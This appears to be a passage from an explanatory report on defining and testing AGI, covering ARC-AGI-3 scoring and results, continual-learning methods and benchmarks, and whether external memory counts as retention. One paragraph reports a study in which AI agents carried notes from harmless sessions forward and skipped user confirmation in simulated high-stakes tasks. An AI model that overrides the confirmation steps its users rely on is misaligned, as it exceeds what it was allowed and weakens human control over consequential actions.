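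Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no program can compute H in general. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for building tests and says it isn't the "one true" definition. The formula counts only information, though he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other resources one might want a system to use sparingly. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The weaker claim is enough for grading AGI, since a framework can require skill acquisition without treating it as the whole of intelligence.

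### How a model with fixed weights picks up a rule

Language models are an awkward case for this definition because their weights normally stay fixed during use, but they can pick up a new rule from a few examples. Suppose the firm pastes in some declarations under an invented tariff, including a 0.4 kg mug in class K, a 3 kg lamp in class M and a 0.7 kg book in class K. The last declaration is for a 0.6 kg vase, with its class left blank.

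The software first splits the text into words and word fragments and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier parts of the text to each list, giving more weight to the parts it scores as more relevant. By the later layers, the list at the blank can reflect which earlier items had similar weights and which class came after them. The final layer turns this list into probabilities, with a high probability for K. The software adds K to the text and repeats the calculation to continue.

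Fixed weights can do this because training adjusts them to predict text, and earlier passages in ordinary text help to predict later ones. For instance, a surname on the first page of a novel will probably come up again. Training therefore produces general procedures for using whatever is in the context window. One simple procedure is to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of the word that followed it. Working out a rule about weights and classes takes more complex calculation, which researchers understand less well.

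Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might propose that weight determines the class, check this against each declaration, notice an exception and revise the rule. Everything it writes becomes part of the context window, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

None of this changes the weights, so the new ability ends with the session. Until then, the model can do something it learned from examples and couldn't do before, which meets the definition of skill acquisition. In Chollet's terms, the weights are part of the system's priors and the declarations are its experience.

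A correct answer doesn't always show learning, however. If the tariff resembles one in the training data, the model may only be using the examples to choose a rule it already knows. To show that the model has learned a new rule, a tester needs one that the model could not have met before.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, builds benchmarks on this principle. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions of its benchmark test learning from examples. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which tests learning through practice.

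Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The models are essentially told that they are playing a game and should win it. They have to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

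The designers tried to keep priors roughly equal between people and machines. The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, that they fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals, along with simple geometry. They contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go". They also have to differ from existing video games and from one another. In practice, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a rough version of the comparison between programs in Chollet's formula.

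Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, which random play may occasionally solve, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out luck, the designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial.

For comparison, ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two of the ten people completed every level of each game it kept, not that a typical person could complete them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. People who gave up are excluded, so the baseline is probably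 harder to match than the average participant's performance.

### Scoring by actions

A system's score on a level is the ratio of the human baseline to the number of actions the system took, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline. A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere.

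Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on its previous competition, the foundation equated efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The two are close but not identical, because the count includes both the actions used to explore a game and those used to carry out a plan once the rules are clear. A better planner can therefore score higher without learning the rules any faster. The count also leaves out thinking. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

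A system's score can depend heavily on its reasoning effort. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, using the same weights on the same games. Oddly, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. Human participants cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A system can thus approach human efficiency in the number of actions it takes while costing far more.

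### From under 1% to 79%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.78%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

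Scores kept rising through the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, an ARC Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also posted in November, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. All these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Several models score close to 100% in a setup that preserves their reasoning between requests.

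GPT-6 Astra's notes give an example of in-context learning over hundreds of moves. In one game, it worked out which cell operated which control and recorded the coordinates. It then wrote plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each instruction was the colour of a moving part. Nobody had told the model that the parts could extend. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more actions than people, even on games the models could solve.

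The best language models can now acquire an unfamiliar skill through practice, though it was reasonable in March to claim that they couldn't. It is harder to tell from the score how close they are to people. A model would score 79% if it finished every level with about an eighth more actions than the baseline, but it could also get that score by matching people on most levels and getting stuck late in some of the games.

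The skills are also limited, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Others did. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought "we're there", though neither gave a definition or a test. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of problems on open-ended tasks.

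ARC-AGI-3 also does not test learning from instruction, since it deliberately provides none. The shipping firm's second system started with the official guidance, and people learn much of their work from instructions like these. A model might be good at discovering rules by trial and error and poor at following a long, badly written manual, or the reverse. Testing the six kinds of learning that Burnell and colleagues list would require several different tests.

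Researchers also disagree about what held the early models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. If so, a low score may partly reflect a model's failure to make out the objects on the grid, and would understate its ability to learn. ARC Prize denies that perception is the limit. It points to one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so the model could see the grid well enough once it had a good strategy. But on another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, so poor perception can't be ruled out there.

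### No second test a week later

None of these scores measures whether a model could still play a game a week after learning it. A model plays each game in a single run and is not tested on it again. Later levels require what the player learned on earlier ones, so a model has to keep track of the rules throughout a game, but it can do this with notes in its context window. The human participants also had only one attempt at each game, so the baseline doesn't measure how much people remember either.

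A test of retention would bring the players back after a week and give them new levels of the same games. Most people would presumably need fewer actions than on their first visit, but a model with fixed weights and no notes would not. Neither the games' scoring nor Chollet's formula penalizes forgetting. For simplicity, Chollet assumed that a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, though he noted that one could extend the definitions to cover learning over a lifetime.

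### Training on similar puzzles

A high score could also come from less obvious preparation. Even if developers never see the test games, they can generate huge numbers of similar ones, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these games, the model may need to learn very little to solve a new one. It would then resemble the system that already had 950 of the 1,000 bits, but it would score like the fast learner, because ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and doesn't directly measure priors.

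ARC Prize takes this objection seriously and believes that something like the problem it describes affected its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's correct pairing of numbers with colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the pairing nor the benchmark's name. This strongly suggests that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

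ARC Prize keeps 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games private. It makes these games harder than the 25 public ones and gives them mostly different mechanics. It uses half of them to test models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half for its competition. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games, as well as systems specially prepared for the benchmark, whether through training on similar games or through a harness with built-in strategies. Academic researchers can't get the private games, so they have to use the public ones. *Schema* (2026) tested its agents on all 25, which contain 183 levels.

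This reply works better against harnesses than against training. ARC Prize can see what software it runs around a model, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and it promises to discount targeted training only "to the extent possible". Because the test games are private, a model is unlikely to have practised them, but it could still have practised thousands of games of the same general type. Developers have had public examples of the format since a preview in July 2025.

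The result of ARC Prize's 2026 competition makes the worry plausible. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Its system, built for the contest, scored about as high on one private set of games as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the other. Similar scores can therefore come from a general-purpose model and from a system designed for these games.

Results across the two formats are a little more informative. In ARC Prize's list of results, a November model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ability to work out rules from examples helped little when it had to find them by acting. The leading models do well on both, which is some evidence of a broader ability, but their developers knew about both formats. Better evidence would come from testing the same models, without further training,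 on a kind of task that nobody had published when they were built.

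## Retaining what was learned: mechanisms and tests

Suppose the shipping firm's system puts a teapot in class M because the teapot and its box weigh 1.4 kg together. A clerk corrects the system, because the new tariff counts only the weight without packaging. The teapot alone weighs 0.9 kg, so it belongs in class K. A month later, a clock arrives in a heavy crate. Whether the system classifies the clock correctly depends on whether it kept the correction, which it could have stored in its context window, external memory or weights.

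### A correction in the context window

The simplest way to keep the correction is never to end the session. The clerk's message stays in the context window as text, and the software usually keeps the numbers it calculated from that text for reuse. When the clock comes up, the model can use information from the message through attention. Nobody has to decide in advance that the message will matter. Its exact wording stays available, as does the text about the teapot that prompted it.

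But everything else stays in the window too. If a day's declarations come to 20,000 words and word fragments, a window of a million is full after 50 working days. Well before then, the model has to take hundreds of thousands of them into account for every new word it writes, which takes time and costs money. Once the window is full, the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which could easily omit a remark about a teapot. Models also don't use everything in a long window equally well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that models with their whole history in the window relied too much on recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant.

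### A correction in external memory

The system can also write a note, such as "use weight without packaging for tariff classes", in a file that outlasts the session. The harness later puts the note into each new context window, or the model searches for it. The note takes up almost no storage, the firm can read and edit it, and a hundred copies of the system can share it. The model still has to apply the note by in-context learning every time, but processing one line takes far less compute than processing a month of declarations.

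This works only if the note is general enough to apply to other cases and specific enough to act on. "Teapots go in class K" is too narrow to help with the clock, and "check declarations carefully" is too vague to help at all. The system also has to find the note again. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each one. The right rule was among those entries on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

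Notes also go out of date. If the government switches to weight with packaging in June, the system would do better without the note. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

Even a correct note can do harm if the system applies it too widely. A note saying "ignore packaging" could lead to the wrong freight charge, which may still depend on the weight with packaging. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without notes from earlier, harmless sessions. In some of those sessions, users had asked the agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, and agents with the notes also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. The paper traced such failures both to agents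 writing notes that were too broad and to agents applying notes more broadly than they were written.

### A correction in the weights

Training the model on the correction changes many weights slightly. No single weight contains the rule, and there is no text for the firm to read. But the model doesn't have to look the rule up, because the changed weights are used in every calculation, and the rule takes up no room in the context window.

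But one teapot is rarely enough to train on. The firm would need many examples of goods with and without packaging, some computing time, its own version of the weights and a new round of tests. If the rule later turns out to be wrong, the firm can't simply delete it. It can restore an older copy of the weights, but then it loses whatever the model has learned since. The most serious risk is that learning about packaging makes the model worse at something else.

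### Catastrophic forgetting in two weights

A network with only two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies the weights, w₁ and w₂, by two inputs and adds the results, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old skill is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with both weights at 1. Its new skill is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0, for which it currently outputs 1.

Training on the new skill changes only w₁, because the second input is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the output. It raises w₁ from 1 to 3, and the network now performs the new skill perfectly. But on the old skill it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Training didn't penalise this error because it included no examples of the old skill.

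The network could have kept both skills. With weights of 3 and −1, it would output 3 for the new example and 2 for the old one. Training on the new example alone can't reach those weights because it never changes w₂. Large networks probably have many settings that would suit both old and new skills, but training only on the new skill can miss them too.

Stopping training early only divides the error between the two skills. If training raises w₁ halfway, to 2, the network is off by 1 on each. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which is keeping what one has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn more. The larger the changes to the weights, the more training favours plasticity over stability. A good remedy has to find weights like 3 and −1, which give no error on either skill.

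An agent with external memory faces a similar trade-off, since it will lose good notes if it overwrites them too readily. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding, 2026) presents 56 test episodes that vary whether an agent should update a memory, keep it or treat it as uncertain.

### Remedies for forgetting

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old skills into the training for new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both examples gives weights of 3 and −1. But developers have to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again, and there are more of them every year.

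Storing all the data and retraining repeatedly can be impractical even for a narrow task. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from Bosch, where machines generated too much data for this approach. Models that predict maintenance needs had to cover 25 product configurations as they came into production. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. Forgetting is thus already manageable in some industrial settings, though predicting maintenance needs is a much smaller task than most of what a language model does.

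Another remedy is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small module added to them. The best-known version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If one block of a network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA adds two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the block. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The firm could store its own module in a small file, and removing the module would restore the original model exactly.

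While the module is switched on, though, it affects every answer, so it can still damage old skills. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could already answer. Its score fell by 89% after they retrained all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. With their method, the model learned just as much and its score fell by only 11%. The method uses a network with a large table of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new fact activates much more than ordinary text does.

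Continual backpropagation, from Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta, is often mentioned alongside these methods but addresses the opposite problem. Sutton considers continual learning essential to intelligence, and his group found that networks trained on one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy on the latest pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about what a far simpler network achieves.

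Their remedy keeps a running estimate of how much each unit in the network contributes. At intervals it replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful units with new, random ones, whose outgoing weights start at zero so that they don't affect the network's output at first. This preserved the network's plasticity, or ability to learn. But the experiment measured performance only on the latest pair each time, so it didn't test whether the network could still do the first pair.

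Some newer methods move knowledge from a temporary store into the weights, which is roughly what many neuroscientists think happens in human sleep. *UniMem* (2026) keeps new or rare tasks in an external store and moves recurring ones into added blocks of weights. Across three models, it gave exactly correct answers more often than the alternatives, by an average of 4.0 percentage points.

In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a model takes in material during an "awake" phase and holds it in short-term memory. It then stops taking input and "sleeps" (IT之家, *告别知识截止日*, 2026). In the first part of sleep, the method adds new weights and trains them to hold the short-term material without overwriting what the model already has. In the second part, which Google calls dreaming, the model generates practice examples, filters them and trains on the rest. When the model learned previously unseen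 languages in several stages, its performance on the earlier material hardly dropped. This is a strong result on the central problem of retaining what was learned, but it comes from a research prototype. In mid-November, Forrester's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) was still discussing what would change if the method shipped.

### Average final accuracy and backward transfer

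Researchers have standard measures for how much a system forgets. They teach it T skills in order and test it on all the skills so far after each one. If a with the subscripts i and j is its score on skill j after learning skill i, then average final accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) are:

$$ACC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j} \qquad\qquad BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

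The first is the average score on all the skills at the end. The second is the average change in each earlier skill between the moment the system learned it and the end. Suppose a system gets these scores:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning skill 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After learning skill 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | |
| After learning skill 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Average final accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.77. Accuracy has fallen by 0.30 on skill 1 and by 0.05 on skill 2, so backward transfer is (−0.30 − 0.05) / 2, or −0.175. Backward transfer can also be positive, for example if learning Italian improves a system's Spanish.

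Neither number is enough by itself. A system that scores 0.50 on everything throughout has a backward transfer of zero, which is better than −0.175, but it may have learned nothing. A system that could already do all three skills before the lessons would get an excellent average and a backward transfer of zero, also without learning anything. The averages also don't show which skill suffered. If the firm uses skill 1 every day, −0.175 understates the harm of losing a third of it.

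### Recall in a new session

These measures put other lessons between learning and testing but, unlike the storage test by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't require a new session. The storage test also sets its delay by how much other material the system has to handle. This is sensible because time affects people and machines differently. A person's memory of a lesson fades even over a quiet weekend, while a file or a set of weights doesn't change. A machine can lose a lesson because the session ends, something overwrites the lesson, or the machine can no longer find it among everything else.

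Hendrycks and colleagues call the three parts of the test associative, meaningful and verbatim memory. The packaging rule would come under associative memory because it is a correction tied to the customer who made it. Meaningful memory includes the what, where, when and how of particular events, so a system might have to recall that the clerk corrected it on a Tuesday about a teapot. Verbatim memory includes recalling a set of items in any order and recalling how the parts of a design were arranged.

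GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on all of these retention tests, although the total score rose from 27% to 57% between the two models. These models, from 2023 and 2025, were tested without notes. A product that keeps notes between sessions might do much better if testers allowed them, but whether they should is disputed.

### Continual Learning Bench

Most work isn't a recall test, so Asawa and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether systems do later work better because of earlier work. It has six sequences of related problems, in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. The problems in each sequence share something that a system can discover only by working through them. Two or three experts in the field checked each sequence for realism.

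In the database sequence, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that works this out early needs fewer queries later, and its reward is the share of the 15 queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system learned is now wrong.

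Reward alone would favour models that were good at databases to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every problem. The gain is the difference between the two average rewards, and they divide it by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,with} - \bar{r}^{\,without}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{\,without}}$$

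Suppose a system needs nine queries per question without memory and six with it, and its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, the system has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, or 33%.

The table gives the results for eight of the twelve systems. "Whole history" means the model keeps everything in its context window until the window is full. "Notepad" means the model keeps and updates its own notes. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems. The reward column shows how much of the gap between GPT-5.4's score without memory and the maximum score each system closed, which is why GPT-5.4 with its whole history has the same figure twice.

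| System | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
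| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of its possible gain. Large margins of error make the order at the top uncertain (±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its whole history), but keeping the whole history worked at least as well as the purpose-built memory systems, the most expensive of which was among the worst. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems generalised wrongly from single cases and retained outdated information. Systems often failed to revise an early wrong hypothesis even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

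Learning was also very uneven. In sales forecasting, the leading system improved by the third problem and stayed better. In the disease studies, it learned almost nothing, although the experts had agreed that there was something to learn. Gain can also overstate how much a system learned. In the database sequence, it came more from the memoryless version often scoring zero than from the version with memory getting better.

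Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into stability and plasticity. They measure stability on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older experience can help, and plasticity on the problems after that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability. "Stability" here means that old knowledge carries over to a changed environment, so it doesn't show whether the system could still do the old version of the task, which backward transfer measures.

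The benchmark is also limited as a test of retention. The winning method never clears the context window, so it doesn't show that anything would survive in a new session. Most sequences have a few dozen problems, so the window can hold a large part of the history, which would not be true after a year at the shipping firm.

These results are also getting old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same twelve systems, with no model newer than that spring. The top system and Claude Code were tied with a gain of 24.1%, slightly below the figure in the paper. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had no score. Given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose over the same months, 25% is probably a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

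### AgentCL and the order of tasks

Whether experience helps depends partly on whether later tasks can use it. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares "compositional" streams of tasks, designed so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, with "naive" streams that have no such guarantee. The tasks involve coding, online research and language reasoning. The gain measures are designed to detect transfer, meaning improvement on later tasks that comes from experience of earlier ones.

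Differences between memory designs barely showed on the naive streams but were clearer on the compositional streams, at least for plasticity. On naive streams and on tasks held back for a final test, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks could therefore make memory seem useless only because nothing learned on one task helps with another.

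On the coding tasks, the best accuracies Shu and colleagues obtained were 66.7% on a compositional stream and 44.5% on a naive one, but the two streams may differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't a measure of learning. On the held-back problems, the best results were 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one. Agents apparently learned things that helped with related tasks but hardly helped with new ones.

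### Notes and weights on one scale

Neither benchmark has yet compared external memory with changes to the weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) made the comparison with coloured-grid puzzles like those of the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Its stream has 200 puzzles of 25 types. Each type appears about three times in a short spell, goes away for about thirty puzzles and then returns with new grids, so a system can reuse the rule but not an old answer.

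Each wrong answer costs the system one point, and so does each worked example it requests. Failing a puzzle costs the full 16. A system that remembers the rule can answer at once and pay nothing. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues stop all further learning and give two tests, one with fresh puzzles of the 25 familiar types and one with 100 types the system has never met. They report how much less the system spends on each test than an identical system without the experience. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash:

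| Learner | Saved on familiar types | Saved on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, storing worked examples only | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, storing a checked program for each type | 65% | 3% |
| GLM, harness with its standard notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, harness told to store a program for each type | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, with changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The harness left to take its own notes did worse than a simple store of old examples. It did very well once it was told what to keep, so the main problem was deciding what to write. A second-hand account, *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), describes the same pattern with a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. One harness loaded its saved notes nearly all of the 175 times a puzzle type came back, but the notes contained general advice and produced no savings.

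Only the changes to the weights clearly helped with new types of puzzle, since the 3% and 7% are within the margin of error. This makes sense, because a program that solves one puzzle is no use for another, while training can improve how a model approaches puzzles in general. The changes also didn't erase what the model had learned earlier, since the same model saved 57% on the familiar types.

The comparison may favor weights more than it appears to, however, because Qwen didn't learn only from its own experience. Between rounds, Lenton and colleagues trained a LoRA module to imitate how GLM, which had expert guidance, would have responded in Qwen's place. They also tried giving Qwen notes written by GLM, which saved at most 34% on familiar types, so the teacher doesn't explain everything. But their attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed. Lorica adds that some of the improvement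 came from Qwen learning to use the harness, which is a real skill but not what readers would first take improvement on unseen puzzles to mean.

More varied training raised Qwen's success rate on new types of puzzle from about 18% to 62% when two users with different puzzles shared one learner. A company with thousands of customers would have far more varied material to train on.

### Memory in Anthropic's products

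In 2026, Anthropic mainly offered external memory for learning after deployment. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude keep information between sessions in storage that the customer controls. According to i-SCOOP, the company's hosted agents can use memory stores that last beyond a session, and customers can make these stores read-only or delete them along with all earlier versions. Because the model's weights don't change, a bad lesson is fairly easy to undo.

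Anthropic also introduced a process called dreaming, which Mahes, a product manager there, announced as a research preview. Between tasks, it reviews the agent's past activity, corrects mistakes and reorganises stored notes. It differs from the part of Google's method with the same name, which changes weights. Lorica describes an experiment in which an agent kept going the wrong way because of an incorrect note about a location, until such a review found the error.

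Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that retaining information is difficult because Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Newer models seem better at this. Lorica mentions an older model that accumulated 413 memory files and a newer one that kept 10, mostly plans and rules it had tested, and got much further. More explicit instructions about memory raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, but stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules.

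## Whether memory outside the model counts

An agent with a few good notes can behave much like one that remembers. Whether it meets the retention criterion depends on whether the grader counts the notes as part of the system. A model with fixed weights can't meet the criterion if the notes don't count. If they do, many of today's products retain something, and the grader only has to measure how much.

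### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues would not count the notes. They use the term "capability contortions" for relying on a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, which they think can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". One example is filling a long context window with an entire codebase because the model can't store what it learned about the code last week. Another is retrieval, in which software searches documents or the internet and puts the results into the context window. They think retrieval hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall facts in its weights and has no store of its own experience that it keeps up to date.

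This is why their storage tests switch off external tools. The rule mentions internet search but not a product's own notes, so a tester could read it as allowing or forbidding notes, though the argument about contortions suggests that it forbids them.

"A Definition of AGI" suggests that real long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA module that continually adjusts the model's weights as experience comes in. A firm can remove such a module as easily as it can delete a folder of notes, so the paper's objection to notes can't be that they are separate from the model. The objection seems to be that notes only give the model something to read, whereas a module changes its calculations.

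### Grading the whole system

Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They would grade the system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. Testing the core model by itself will get harder, because companies often don't disclose their products' internal workings and the parts may be hard to separate. It will also be less informative, since customers use the whole product. For memory, they would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so.

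They admit that this has drawbacks. The intelligence one attributes to a model would depend on its harness, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues would settle such questions test by test, and at least give the human comparison group the same tools.

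Giving people and AI systems the same tools works badly in tests of simple recall. If a test asked for a phone number after 48 hours and allowed notes, nearly everyone would write the number down and read it out, so the test would no longer measure memory. Allowing the same tools makes more sense in tests of skill. A person with a month of notes on customs classification can still be slow or wrong, so the test would still separate good learners from bad ones.

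### Written reasoning as a workaround

The argument about contortions also seems to apply to written reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues allow. A language model that can't solve a logic puzzle in one pass can often solve it by writing out the steps and reading them back. This uses a strength in reading and writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, which fits their definition of a contortion rather well. Yet they tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which automatically determines when the model reasons at length. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-4 earned none, and written reasoning probably accounts for some of the difference. A file of notes is also text that the model writes and reads back, so if written reasoning counts as part of the system, the notes arguably should too.

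One possible reply is that memory outside the model takes too much computation. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts inefficient and computationally demanding, which is true of a window containing a month of declarations. But written reasoning and training also take a lot of computation, while a one-line note about packaging takes little. Efficiency is a good reason to prefer one design over another, but it doesn't show which abilities a system has.

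A better reply is that long contexts don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of experience. Reasoning only has to last until the model solves the problem, but memory that fails after a few weeks is inadequate. This is a strong objection to never ending the session. It applies less clearly to notes, which can summarise a month in a page. Tests could show whether notes remain reliable over months, but not under a rule that switches them off.

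People also use notes, and checking a dosage table doesn't make a doctor forgetful. The doctor still remembers that the table exists, roughly what is in it and when to look. Someone who could form no new memories and relied entirely on a notebook would be seriously impaired, however good the notebook was. A model in a new session is closer to the second case, since it has only what the harness loads or what it happens to search for. The comparison with people therefore supports allowing notes but doesn't show that notes replace memory.

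The most useful distinction is probably where the information came from. Written reasoning and a system's own notes are products of its own work, while an internet search brings in what other people know. On this view, a note about the clerk's correction would count and a search for the tariff would not, which also addresses Burnell and colleagues' worry about the history test. A strategy for a particular task that engineers put into the harness would not count either, because it is their work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize at first excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the software around it.

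Switching off part of a system also risks failing it for the wrong reason. Because Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, their definition implies that every AGI would pass the storage tests with its tools disabled. A system that kept all its experience in files would not qualify, even if it did any office job well for ten years, and most people would conclude that something was wrong with the definition. For images, by contrast, they already judge the result, even though they accept that people often need tools to draw a complicated picture while an AI system generates one directly.

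### One model, two scores

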